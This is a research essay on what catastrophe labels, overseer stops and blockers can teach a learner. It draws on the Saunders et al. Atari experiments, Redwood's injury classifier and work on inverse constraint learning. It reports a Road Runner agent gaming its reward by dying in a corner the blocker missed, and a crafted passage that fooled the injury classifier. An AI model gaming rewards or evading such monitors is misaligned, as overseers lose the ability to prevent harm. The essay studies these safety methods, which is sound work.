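*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes Redwood Research's injury classifier, whose initial training set had 166,210 story passages. Contractors had labelled 10% of them injurious. These labels could carry at most about 78,000 bits, more than seventy times the maximum for Pong, because there were about eight times as many labels and each could carry about nine times as much.

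The share of injuries was high because the researchers deliberately picked story openings that made an injury more likely. Injuries were otherwise too rare. In a separate test set of 100,033 passages, 2.4% were injurious. At that rate, the training labels could have carried at most about 27,000 bits.

They then paid people to write injurious passages that the classifier would wrongly accept, first unaided and later with software that suggested words to change. Other contractors checked some of these passages. Not all the passages counted as injurious, so the labels were split almost evenly.

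| Set of labels | Number of labels | Share catastrophic | Ceiling per label (bits) | Ceiling in total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, untrained agent | 19,900 | 0.6% | 0.053 | 1,060 |
| Pong, careful agent (hypothetical) | 12,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00018 | 2,200 |
| Injuries, initial set | 166,210 | 10% | 0.47 | 78,000 |
| Injuries, written unaided | 1,492 | 46% | 0.995 | 1,500 |
| Injuries, written with software | 4,904 | 62% | 0.96 | 4,700 |

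The ceiling for the last two rows leaves out the information in the passages themselves. A person wrote each passage believing that it described an injury, so the passage is evidence of what that person counts as an injury. In Pong, the agent produced the cases, so they gave the blocker no information about the overseer.

Contractors could answer "Unsure", but the researchers counted those answers as injurious to be cautious, so the classifier's training labels didn't record when contractors were unsure. Merging three possible answers into two lowered the maximum information per label from 1.58 bits to 1 bit. The researchers also repeated injurious passages up to five times in training to make the two classes more even, which gave those passages more weight but added no information.

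### What a stop reveals about severity

To work out what the bits are about, a learner needs some model of how the overseer decides. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behaviour as a choice among options, in which people tend to pick whatever leads to a higher reward. They apply this to a person who can switch a robot off. The person either presses the button, which leaves the robot where it is, or does nothing, which lets it carry on. The chance of a stop is

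P(stop) = exp(*b* *r*_halt) / (exp(*b* *r*_halt) + exp(*b* *r*_continue)),

where *r*_halt and *r*_continue are the total rewards, by the person's own standards, of stopping and of carrying on. The number *b* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At *b* = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at very high *b* the person is practically never wrong.

The learner uses the formula in reverse. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each value that carrying on might have, multiplies each probability by the chance of a stop if that value were the true one, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For example, let *b* = 1 and *r*_halt = 0, and suppose the learner considers three values equally likely.

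| Value of carrying on | Chance of a stop | Belief before the stop | Belief after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.27 | 33% | 12% |
| −3 | 0.95 | 33% | 43% |
| −30 | 1.00 | 33% | 45% |

The stop is good evidence that carrying on would have been bad, but it barely helps distinguish a bad outcome from one ten times as bad. It would take 48 stops in a row, all in the same situation, for the learner to assign −30 ten times the probability of −3.

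Jeon and colleagues propose that a robot should ask for whichever feedback has the highest *expected information gain*, the average amount by which an answer would reduce the robot's uncertainty. This is the average of log₂ [P(*y* | *r*) / P(*y*)] over possible answers *y* and rewards *r*. In the example, seeing whether the overseer stops the robot provides 0.45 bits on average, but only 0.024 bits if the learner already knows that the value is either −3 or −30.

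The learner gets only a little information about severity, all of it from the overseer's mistakes. With *b* = 1, the overseer lets an outcome worth −3 through about 1 time in 21 and an outcome worth −30 almost never. A careless overseer with *b* = 0.1 would stop the first 57% of the time and the second 95% of the time, making it much easier for the learner to tell them apart. A perfect overseer would stop both every time, so the learner couldn't tell which was worse. The more reliably an overseer prevents catastrophes, the less the learner can infer from the stops about how bad each one would have been.

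In the model, the person presses the button whenever stopping is the better option, whereas an overseer who blocks only catastrophes lets many poor actions through. Replacing *r*_halt with the value of the worst acceptable outcome would account for this difference. It would move the dividing line, but everything far below the line would still get the same label.

A missed stop can mislead a learner that assumes the overseer is more careful than they are. Suppose an action is worth −3 and a tired overseer lets it pass. A learner that assumes *b* = 10 puts the chance of such a lapse at less than one in a trillion, so it will conclude that the action was fine. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found in simulations that overestimating *b* harmed learning much more than underestimating it. Assuming a high *b* would be a serious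 error for overseers as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

A learner can learn more from a stop if it knows what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either stop a robot near lava or correct its path. When every available correction led through lava, the person tended to choose the stop. A learner that took the rejected corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad and did better in new layouts. But when the simulated person chose between stopping and correcting at random, treating that choice as informative made the learner's conclusions worse.

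The timing of a stop can also carry information. Ghosal and colleagues model a person who sees the robot's whole planned path and chooses the step at which to stop it. A path of 20 steps has 21 possible stopping points, so the choice could carry up to 4.4 bits. The Pong record already includes timing information because the overseer judged every frame.

### Stops, comparisons and demonstrations

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how much different kinds of feedback reveal. In their simulated grids, the reward is a weighted sum of features such as distance from the goal and contact with lava. The learner knows the features and has to find the weights. The teacher never makes a mistake, so every piece of feedback gives at least one condition of the form

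*w* · (Φ(preferred path) − Φ(rejected path)) ≥ 0,

where *w* is the list of weights and Φ adds up the features along a path, counting later steps for less. Each condition rules out some of the possible weights. The researchers measured what share remained.

The experiment used one small grid with two features. The learner received between 1 and 20 pieces of feedback, and each test was repeated 100 times. Demonstrations, in which the teacher shows the best path, ruled out the most possible weights at every amount of feedback tested. Comparisons, in which the teacher picks the better of two paths, ruled out nearly as many after 15 or 20 pieces. Corrections to the learner's own path ruled out fewer, and emergency stops always ruled out the fewest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, and emergency stops still ruled out the fewest.

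Stops do badly because each one compares a path only with a shortened version of itself, so it can reveal something only about features on that path. If an overseer stops a car in a street with no cyclists, the learner finds out nothing about cyclists. A comparison can involve any two paths, including two terrible ones, and a demonstration ranks the path shown above every alternative.

Larian and colleagues also tested the learned rewards in new layouts. They generated 50 layouts for each of two kinds of grid, held ten back from teaching, and ran the experiment ten times. When an algorithm chose the most informative layouts and feedback, the learner lost little or no reward in the new layouts, even if it had learned only from stops. But in the lava grids, the learner needed an average of 12.0 teaching layouts with stops, against 7.5 with comparisons and 5.5 with demonstrations. Maps of all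 50 lava layouts show an average loss of 0.188 after learning from stops and no loss with the other kinds of feedback. In the plain grids, though, the learner needed 5.8 layouts with stops, fewer than with comparisons or corrections.

Stops did better than comparisons in new lava layouts when the feedback was chosen at random. Touching lava had by far the largest weight, −8, compared with −2 for standing next to it. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, whereas two random paths seldom differed in whether they touched it. This is encouraging for catastrophe labels because it suggests that a weak form of feedback can do well if it is concentrated on what matters most. However, the researchers gave the learner "on lava" as a ready-made feature, so it had to learn how much lava mattered but didn't have to work out that lava was the reason for the stops.

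The ranking of the other kinds of feedback depends on the person giving it. Jeon and colleagues found that, in simulated grids, it was best to request demonstrations early and comparisons later for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that this order doesn't always hold. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people chose carefully, but less informative when they made many mistakes. A careless demonstrator has many uninformative paths to choose from, while a well-chosen comparison offers only two options, and either choice reveals something.

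### What the count leaves out

A bit count can include labels that have no bearing on the question that matters. In the imaginary town, each new label from the painted crossings adds to *N* × *H*(*p*) but doesn't help the learner choose between the rule about people and the rule about crossings. If the learner considers the two rules equally likely, a single label for somebody crossing elsewhere gives one full bit of information about which rule is right.

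The injury experiment shows a similar difference in practice. Ziegler and colleagues kept the number of training labels fixed and replaced 18,910 ordinary passages with passages from their attacks on the classifier, including automatic paraphrases. The ceiling rose by about 8%, from 78,000 bits to roughly 84,500. Yet contractors using the software took 26 minutes to find a passage that fooled the classifier, up from 13.

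The count also leaves out the learner's prior assumptions. Suppose there are a million possible scenes and the learner assigns equal probability to every way of labelling them. A label for one scene then gives no information about any other, so the learner needs all million labels. In Pong, the blocker received images 105 pixels high. A learner built with the correct assumption that the forbidden zone was everything below some row of pixels would need fewer than seven bits to identify the row.

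Language models start with far more knowledge than the Pong blocker did. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, tries to explain why reinforcement learning improves them so quickly. A model can improve markedly within ten training steps, even though an attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and earn only a single pass or fail. The essay's explanation is that those few bits all concern success at the task, and that a trained model is already only a few bits away from doing it well. Such feedback could not teach a model language from scratch. The argument assumes that the reward measures exactly what people want. If catastrophe labels match some other feature equally well, a few bits could teach a capable model that feature just as quickly.

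## Labels mark a boundary and leave the ranking of outcomes open

Suppose an overseer with unlimited time and attention correctly labelled every outcome an agent could bring about as catastrophic or not. The learner could then identify every catastrophic outcome, but it couldn't infer which of the others people prefer, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't help.

Let *V*(*x*) be the value of outcome *x* by the overseer's standards, and let *t* be the lowest value the overseer will tolerate. The overseer marks *x* as catastrophic when

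*V*(*x*) < *t*.

Any value function that puts the same outcomes below *t* produces the same labels, however much it differs from *V* about everything else. For example, one person may mind a late arrival much more than a scraped door, and another may feel the opposite. If both people tolerate both outcomes, their labels for them are identical.

Suppose a car journey has fifteen possible outcomes, five catastrophic and ten acceptable. Ignoring ties, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to rank the acceptable ones, and all of them fit the labels equally well. If the learner considers every ranking equally likely, it lacks about 22 bits of information about the order of the acceptable outcomes and about 7 bits about the order of the catastrophes. The labels supply 11.6 bits, enough to pick out the right five catastrophes from 3,003 possible sets, which is a little over a quarter of the information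 in the full ranking. This share shrinks as the number of outcomes grows. Ranking a hundred acceptable outcomes takes about 525 bits, and a hundred binary labels can carry at most 100 bits.

Labels on *risky* actions can avoid this problem if the overseer trades risk against benefit. Suppose a collision is worth −1,000, *t* is 0, and the overseer judges actions by their expected value. If delivering a parcel on time is worth 1, the overseer will block the delivery van once the chance of a collision exceeds about 1 in 1,000. If getting a patient to hospital is worth 10, the overseer will allow an ambulance a collision risk of up to about 1 in 100. From enough labels at different levels of risk, a learner could infer that the patient matters ten times as much as the parcel. In principle, it could recover the whole value function this way, apart from the choice of units.

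But an overseer who blocks every action above a fixed level of risk, whatever the trip is for, reveals nothing about what trips are worth. A fixed limit is closer to what people usually want from a rule against catastrophes, and it is what the overseer uses in most arguments for simple labels.

### Optimizing inside the permitted region

In the blocking procedure, the agent's ranking of acceptable outcomes comes from the reward. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts two conditions from Christiano that make this explicit. The first is that people could be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. The second is that requiring acceptable behaviour doesn't make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting both count as acceptable. Under these conditions, the lack of a ranking in the labels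 does no harm, but only because the reward is supposed to supply one.

The reward may leave out much of what people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world where the attributes people value compete for limited resources and the agent's reward includes only some of them. They prove that if the agent's optimization converges to some state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the agent could reduce that attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on one the reward includes, and score higher.

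Their example is a content recommendation system. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

We can add a catastrophe label to this example by assuming that no attribute can fall below zero and that a perfect blocker stops every state with a total value under 16.

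| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Total value | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Agent without a blocker | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Agent with a blocker | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 14 |

The blocker helps a lot here, raising the result from 14.1 to 16 and lowering the agent's own score by about 1%. In a more general version of the model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people's losses can be arbitrarily large if the neglected attributes can fall far enough. A perfect blocker would limit those losses.

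The agent stops at the floor, though. The overseer chose 16 as the least that people could tolerate, and 16 is what they get because the agent's reward favors other things. If the reward covers most of what people value, the agent may stay well above the floor without any blocking. The harm from the missing ranking therefore depends on the reward and on how hard the agent optimizes it.

An agent's values can go wrong by misrating a single state, as well as by leaving something out. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. People rate the result 0.9 if both trains go straight on, 0.7 if only train 2 turns, 0.4 if only train 1 turns, and 0 if both turn, which makes them crash. Suppose the agent's values match people's in the first three cases but rate the crash at 1.0. If the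 agent is powerful enough, it will cause the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that, in a finite world where people consider no state perfect, training that tolerates disagreement about even one state can permit an agent that brings about the worst state.

A single, perfectly enforced catastrophe label would rule out the crash. The agent could still rank the three remaining states in any of six ways, and two of those rankings put the state that people rate at 0.4 first.

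Cross and colleagues also show that training can tolerate more errors when people consider more of the states perfect. Similarly, the lack of a ranking in the labels does no harm if people don't care which acceptable outcome they get. If they do care, one option is to have the agent optimize less. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as the quantilizer, which picks from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one.

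### Where harm has happened and where it has become inevitable

The threshold model assumes each outcome has already happened. A blocker has to act before the outcome occurs, so its boundary depends on how the agent moves as well as on what people value.

The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as a car touching a pedestrian. A state is safe if some way of controlling the agent keeps it out of the failure set forever, even against the worst disturbances the model allows, such as wind or poor grip. Every other state belongs to the *point-of-no-return set*, which control theorists call the backward reachable tube. This set includes the whole failure set, along with the states in which the harm hasn't happened yet but the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding it.

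A car travelling at 15 metres per second on a dry road, and braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, stops in 15 metres. On ice, where it might brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 75 metres. If somebody is standing 40 metres ahead in a lane too narrow for swerving, the car on the dry road can stop in time and the car on ice can no longer avoid hitting them, even though people object to the same thing in both cases.

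In the Pong experiment the two sets nearly coincided. The agent could move the paddle upwards just before it entered the forbidden zone, so labelling the last moment to avoid the harm was close to labelling the harm. Saunders and colleagues contrast this with losing a point, where the critical error often came hundreds of frames earlier. If they had defined losing a point as the catastrophe, the overseer would have had to block moves long before anything visibly went wrong, and would have needed real skill at the game.

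### What a learner recovers from safe behaviour

The difference between the two sets matters for reading values off a learned boundary. The clearest results come from *inverse constraint learning*, which infers a rule from the behavior of an expert who obeys it. For example, a learner is given examples of someone driving through a forest, along with the driver's destination. It finds quicker routes that the driver didn't take and infers that something forbids them. One might expect it to learn where the trees are.

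Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that it generally learns the point-of-no-return set instead. They start with a lemma about two drivers. One avoids only hitting trees, while the other avoids every state from which hitting a tree is inevitable. Both drive in exactly the same way, so no amount of safe driving can show which rule a driver has in mind. The first driver can't enter the point-of-no-return set without later hitting a tree, and the second never hits a tree because the set includes the collisions themselves.

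Their theorem describes what the learner does with such data.

1. The learner begins with no constraint. It trains a policy to pursue the driver's goal, with enough randomness that it sometimes visits every state.
2. It trains a classifier to tell the states that this policy visits from the states that the expert visits.
3. The best possible classifier gives state *s* the score log(*ρ*_learner(*s*) / *ρ*_expert(*s*)), where *ρ* measures how often each of them visits *s*.
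4. The expert never enters the point-of-no-return set, so there the score is infinite. Everywhere else the expert sometimes visits, and the score is finite.

The states with an infinite score are therefore exactly the point-of-no-return set. The proof assumes perfect optimization and an expert whose behaviour covers every safe state. Real experts don't cover them all, though demonstrations of many different tasks cover more of them.

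Qadri and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to get past a round obstacle. They made an agile version, with a wide range of speeds and turning rates, and a sluggish one with less than half that range. The experts were trained policies, not people, and they knew where the obstacle was. The learner trained on about 200 demonstrations with varied starting points and goals. The researchers then calculated the true point-of-no-return sets and compared them with what the learner had inferred.

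For both cars the learned constraint resembled the point-of-no-return set, and it was larger for the sluggish car even though the obstacle was the same size. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations covered thinly. They suggest that other researchers might have missed the effect because experiments in this field often use agile systems. These can turn away or stop almost at once, so the point-of-no-return set looks like the obstacle itself.

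The effect of moving a constraint from one car to another depends on which car it came from. The agile car's constraint forbids little more than the obstacle itself. A sluggish car trained under it learns to turn early enough for its own steering and loses nothing. The sluggish car's constraint makes an agile car too cautious, because it forbids states that the agile car could easily escape. It may even leave the agile car no permitted route to the goal.

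Qadri and colleagues say that moving the constraint from a moderately agile car to a sluggish one also causes excess caution. This doesn't seem to follow from their definitions. Any state that is hopeless for the moderately agile car is also hopeless for the sluggish one, so forbidding it rules out nothing the sluggish car could have done safely.

Errors in the learner's model of the dynamics can add a further error to the constraint it infers. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses a model to generate paths the expert might have taken, without anyone having to carry out the dangerous ones. It also analyzes how the recovered constraint changes when the assumed dynamics are wrong. For example, a learner that overestimates how well a car brakes may misinterpret why the driver slowed down.

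### Why blocking decisions have the same mixture

The theorem applies to demonstrations, not labels. An overseer who labels finished scenes can mark the failure set directly, much as Redwood's contractors did when they judged whether a passage described an injury. An overseer who blocks actions has to step in while the harm is still avoidable, and presumably does so when recovery starts to look doubtful. If so, blocking decisions also mix judgements about harm with judgements about what the agent can do.

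An experiment with human supervisors supports this inference. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a supervisor predicts a robot's path using a mental model of its steering that may be wrong. Participants drove a simulated robot for one minute to learn how it handled, then watched robots approach an obstacle and chose when to intervene. Of 440 interventions, 397 came while the robot could still have avoided the obstacle, and the other 43 came when it was already inside the true point-of-no-return set.

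The researchers fitted each person's interventions to a range of possible turning rates. One participant's choices best fitted a robot that turned at three-quarters of its real rate. Among the 11 people in the results, three had boundaries close to the true one, three kept about as far away as if the obstacle were twice its size, and five preferred gradual, early turns. The researchers excluded anyone whose fitted boundary was less cautious than the true one, which tilts the sample towards caution. Although everyone had the same instruction to prevent collisions with the obstacle, their boundaries still differed.

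When the robots used each supervisor's fitted boundary for their own steering, unnecessary interventions in a later task fell from an average of 12.5 per trial to 7.3, so the boundary did predict some of the supervisors' behavior. But it combines a belief about how well the robot can turn with a preference for how much safety margin to add. The model has a separate setting for each, and a learner would want to keep them apart. This is difficult because a supervisor who underestimates the robot's steering can intervene in nearly the same places as one who prefers a wide margin.

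In the driving example, a blocker trained on the dry-road car acts when somebody is 15 metres ahead. If engineers move it to the icy car, it will act 60 metres too late. This reverses the result for learned constraints, where moving from an agile car to a sluggish one was harmless because the sluggish car had trained to respect the constraint in advance. A blocker that acts only at the boundary leaves no time for early braking. In the other direction, the icy car's blocker would stop the dry-road car 75 metres from every pedestrian. That distance reflects how slowly the icy car brakes, but somebody who mistook it for a human value might conclude that people object to any moving car within 75 metres of them.

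Qadri and colleagues propose, as future work, a way to separate the failure set from the effects of the dynamics. Researchers would collect demonstrations under several kinds of dynamics, learn a constraint from each, and keep only the states that every constraint forbids. This would retain the failure set, which lies inside every point-of-no-return set, and remove states that are dangerous only for some vehicles.

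How well this works depends on which vehicles the researchers choose. If the vehicles differ only in agility, their sets nest inside one another and the intersection is the most agile vehicle's set, so the less agile ones add nothing. Vehicles with different strengths, such as one that brakes well and another that steers well, would help more. If researchers apply the method to blockers, a catastrophe that even one blocker misses disappears from the intersection. The result could help people work out what an overseer objects to, but it would be a poor blocker. Engineers would still have to work out each new vehicle's own point of no return.

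Another possibility, which Qadri and colleagues suggest, is to learn constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics, rather than from raw positions and headings. That would help only if somebody already knew which features to use.

### Judging outcomes and judging decisions

The same problem arises for an overseer who reviews a complete record and has no need to step in. In *Learning with catastrophes*, an ideal overseer called the oracle can judge any transcript of an agent's observations and actions, including invented ones. Christiano's labelling rules, described earlier, make it judge the decision as well as the result. The oracle would not apply the catastrophe label to a car that hits somebody who falls from a footbridge, but it presumably would to a car that races through a red light, even if the crossing happened to be empty.

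Rohin Shah objected in a comment to judging outcomes alone. If the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, it could show the agent a camera image of an injured child no matter what the agent did. Every policy would fail in that environment, so the problem would have no solution.

An oracle that judged only outcomes would also break the training method in the post. The method searches for environments in which the agent causes a catastrophe, adds each one to the training data, and repeats until it finds no more. The search could always find the rigged environment again, so the training would never end.

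Shah saw two possible solutions, limiting what the environment can do or having the oracle judge actions as well. Shah suspected that the second would come down to asking whether actions would "knowably" cause something bad. The aim would then have shrunk from preventing every catastrophe to preventing the foreseeable ones. Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that Christiano's labelling rules already cover this. An agent told never to let a catastrophe happen would also spend a lot of its resources on foreseeing and preventing disasters, at the expense of its main task. Shah and rmoehn eventually agreed that the oracle must decide whether to hold the agent accountable, and that the post should have stated this requirement. Christiano's later post *low stakes alignment* concedes that it is still not quite clear how to formulate catastrophes.

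Judging decisions seems the better choice. Unlike labels on outcomes, the overseer's verdicts on decisions also reflect what it is reasonable to demand of an agent, which is itself a value. The drawback is that these verdicts depend on the overseer's beliefs about what was likely and what the agent could have known.

Suppose an overseer blocks an action when *p* × *h* > *m*, where *p* is the overseer's estimate of the chance of harm, *h* is how bad the harm would be, and *m* is the expected harm the overseer will tolerate. Two overseers set *m* at 5. One rates a collision at 1,000 and puts its chance at 1%, while the other rates it at 100 and puts its chance at 10%. Both get 10, so both block. As long as these tenfold differences hold, their labels will match in every case, although one overseer thinks a collision is ten times as bad as the other does. Cross and colleagues cite Armstrong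 and Mindermann's (2018) more general result that nobody can deduce an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour alone. Here the overseers may be rational and disagree about the odds. Cases with known odds, such as a collision that is already certain, would help to tell them apart.

Beliefs can also change while values stay the same. An overseer who finds out that the car's brakes are better than they thought will start to allow approaches they blocked the week before, so the record will contain opposite verdicts on nearly identical situations. A learner that treats every label as a statement of values could infer that the overseer now minds less about hitting people.

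## When the labeller's reason and the learned feature differ

A learner can attach the labels to the wrong feature even if the overseer's beliefs and values never change. In the imaginary town, where everybody crossed at painted crossings, a rule about people and a rule about crossings both fit the whole record. The crossing is a *shortcut feature*, meaning it matches the labels in training but isn't the labeller's reason for them.

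More careful labelling does not remove the problem. Write *f* for the rule that follows the overseer's reason and *g* for the rule that follows the shortcut. After seeing a set of labels *D*, a learner that updates its beliefs by the laws of probability compares the two rules like this:

P(*f* | *D*) / P(*g* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *f*) / P(*D* | *g*)] × [P(*f*) / P(*g*)].

If *f* and *g* give the same verdict on every training case, the labels are equally likely under both rules, and the first ratio on the right is 1. The labels therefore don't change how much the learner favours one rule over the other, which depends only on its prior.

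There are also more than two rules to choose from. In the town, the learner never saw the car about to hit someone who wasn't on a crossing. Suppose it also never saw the car drive over an occupied crossing without hitting anyone, which could happen when the pedestrian had nearly reached the far kerb. Each of these two cases could be labelled catastrophic or not, so four rules fit the labels the learner saw.

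| Rule | Person away from a crossing | Occupied crossing, nobody in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Block if the car would hit a person | Block | Allow |
| Block if the car would drive over an occupied crossing | Allow | Block |
| Block only if both are true | Allow | Allow |
| Block if either is true | Block | Block |

All four rules get a perfect score in the town. Outside it, the second and third let the car hit somebody, while the fourth is safe but too cautious. So the same gap in the labels can lead to false negatives, false positives or both.

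Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Magical Categories" makes the general argument using a story, which he could not trace to a source, about an army that wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did well on photographs held back from training but failed in use. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. The essay mainly argues against a proposal to teach an AI system about human happiness with examples such as smiling faces, because a vast number of tiny pictures of smiles might also fit those examples.

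Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) later measured this effect under controlled conditions in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water. The networks were accurate on average but much less accurate on waterbirds pictured on land, even though the other 5% of the waterbird training pictures showed the bird against land and were correctly labelled. A few such examples make it possible to learn the right rule, but a network may still rely on the shortcut.

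### How often a separating case turns up

Most records of catastrophes probably contain far fewer separating cases than that. Suppose one occurs once in every 100,000 frames, and the overseer labels 20,000 frames chosen at random. The chance that none of them separates the two features is

(1 − 1/100,000)^20,000 ≈ e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82.

A test set of another 20,000 frames has the same 82% chance of containing no frame that separates the two rules. There is a 67% chance that neither set contains one, in which case the blocker could learn either rule and the test would not reveal which. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the overseer would need to label about 300,000 frames, which would take 67 hours at 0.8 seconds a frame, the pace of the overseers in Pong.

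The odds are worse with real frames, because an overseer watches them in sequence and rare situations come in clusters. A stretch of 20,000 frames is therefore more likely to miss them altogether. But an agent that keeps playing for 16 million frames would meet about 160 separating cases at this rate, and many more if it could earn extra reward in them.

### Blocking catastrophes in three Atari games

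Something like this seems to have happened in experiments by Saunders and colleagues in 2017. Besides Pong, with its forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, they trained agents on two other Atari games and chose a catastrophe for each. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at descending aliens from behind barriers, the catastrophe was shooting those barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, it was losing a life on the first level. A person oversaw each agent for about four and a half hours before a blocker took over.

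Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Pong and Space Invaders, agents overseen first by the human and then by the blocker caused none, and they still learned to play well.

The researchers then used the Pong blocker with agents it had never guarded. Some used the same learning algorithm with different settings, and one used a different algorithm. Another had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, so it started with a strong habit of going there. The blocker prevented every catastrophe without preventing any of these agents from mastering the game.

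This is good evidence that the Pong blocker had learned the intended rule, since an agent drawn to the zone should expose gaps in the blocker that a cautious agent would never reach. But the rule was little more than a threshold on the paddle's height. The overseer's reason for blocking was itself a visible feature, so the blocker had little room to learn a shortcut.

Road Runner was harder, partly because the agent could gain points by dying. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. Reinforcement learning agents had found this trick before, and the researchers call it the "Score Exploit". An early version of the blocker stopped the usual form of the exploit, and for a long time the agent rarely died.

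After 16 million frames, the death rate climbed nearly to the level of an agent with no oversight. Video showed the bird running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote to kill it. That position looks different from the rest of the screen, and Saunders and colleagues write that it "presumably" made the blocker fail. An even earlier blocker had failed in other positions.

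The overseers blocked actions when the bird was about to die, in the corner as anywhere else on the screen. The blocker used some feature that matched this reason well enough on most of the screen but badly in the corner. Nobody established which feature it was. The researchers could have tested this by moving the same bird and coyote around the screen and watching how the blocker's score changed.

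They went back instead to the 20,000 training frames and looked for mistakes in the labels. After 20 minutes of corrections they retrained the blocker, and the average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 with no oversight. The goal was no deaths at all, but at the new rate there would still be about 1,600 over another 16 million frames.

### A classifier for injuries in stories

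Redwood Research's 2022 experiment aimed for much higher reliability, with a concept that couldn't be defined by a line on a screen. A language model generated a fourth sentence to follow three sentences of fan fiction, and a classifier had to reject the new sentence if somebody was injured in it. Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries arbitrarily, as a stand-in for a catastrophe that many non-experts could recognize.

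The definition of an injurious sentence given to contractors needed several clauses. On the most natural reading of the text, the new sentence had to introduce an injury to a person or animal, or reveal that an existing injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to begin by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted as injuries, and any answer of "Unsure" was counted as an injury during training.

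The researchers also set a very cautious threshold, and in the final tests the system rejected any sentence that scored above roughly 0.002 out of 1. They chose the lowest threshold at which people still liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. In direct comparisons, people preferred the filtered version about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

Ziegler said in an AXRP interview that they had to measure quality because a classifier that called everything unsafe would otherwise have looked perfect. At the chosen thresholds, the classifiers rejected about 30% of randomly selected passages. In use, they rejected between 50% and 60% of the model's proposals, because the system retried most often on the prompts where rejections were most likely. Depending on the classifier, 3 to 13 of the 5,000 prompts produced no acceptable sentence in a hundred attempts.

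The filter cut the share of injurious sentences from about 2.4% to about 0.003%, or one in 33,000. This estimate is rough because it is based on two misses among 2,447 injurious sentences, and the statistical range runs from zero to 0.007%. The classifier was trained only on ordinary labelled passages. Adding passages that people had written to fool it made no measurable difference on ordinary stories.

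The low failure rate is impressive for a yes-or-no label, but much of it is due to the low threshold, which also made the classifier reject about a quarter of the harmless sentences in the test. At that threshold, a feature that only roughly tracks injuries can still catch almost all of them, as long as it raises the score a little whenever somebody gets hurt. The failure rate is therefore weaker evidence that the classifier learned the concept of injury than it first appears.

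A low threshold can't catch an obvious injury that scores even lower. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes looking for wording that would get past the classifier. The resulting passage began with a calm conversation about a garden, and its last sentence opened with "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, below the threshold. Ziegler wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that Redwood's original announcement had been too positive.

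### Wrong labels, weak models and shortcuts

It is tempting to treat every one of these failures as a shortcut. But a catastrophe can get past a blocker for at least three reasons, and only one of them involves a difference between the overseer's reason and a feature that fits the labels:

- The labels are wrong. The overseer meant to block something and didn't, or someone recorded the decision incorrectly.
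- The labels are right, but the model is too small or too poorly trained to reproduce them.
- The labels are right and the model reproduces them, using a feature that stops matching the overseer's reason in some new situation.

The Road Runner repair suggests that wrong labels caused much of the trouble in that game. The researchers changed some labels on frames they already had, and deaths fell by 95%. If the problem in the corner had been only a missing example, correcting other frames would have helped only by luck.

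Wrong labels can also create a shortcut if the mistakes follow a pattern, whereas random mistakes mostly blur the boundary. If an overseer tends to miss deaths in one corner of the screen, then being in that corner predicts the label "allowed", and a better learner will reproduce the exception more faithfully. Similarly, the inattentive testers in Anthropic's command-line experiment let more dangerous commands through later in a session, so a learner trained on their labels could learn to treat lateness as a sign of safety.

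Much of the evidence suggests that Redwood's classifier was a weak model. At an ordinary cutoff of 0.5, it classed more than 99% of a held-out set of deceptive passages as harmless, although contractors had labelled most passages of that type injurious. Ziegler concluded that the small models the researchers used had failed to fit this part of the data at all. Ziegler described such misses as failures of capability, because a model that gets the labels wrong has not learned an alternative feature that fits them.

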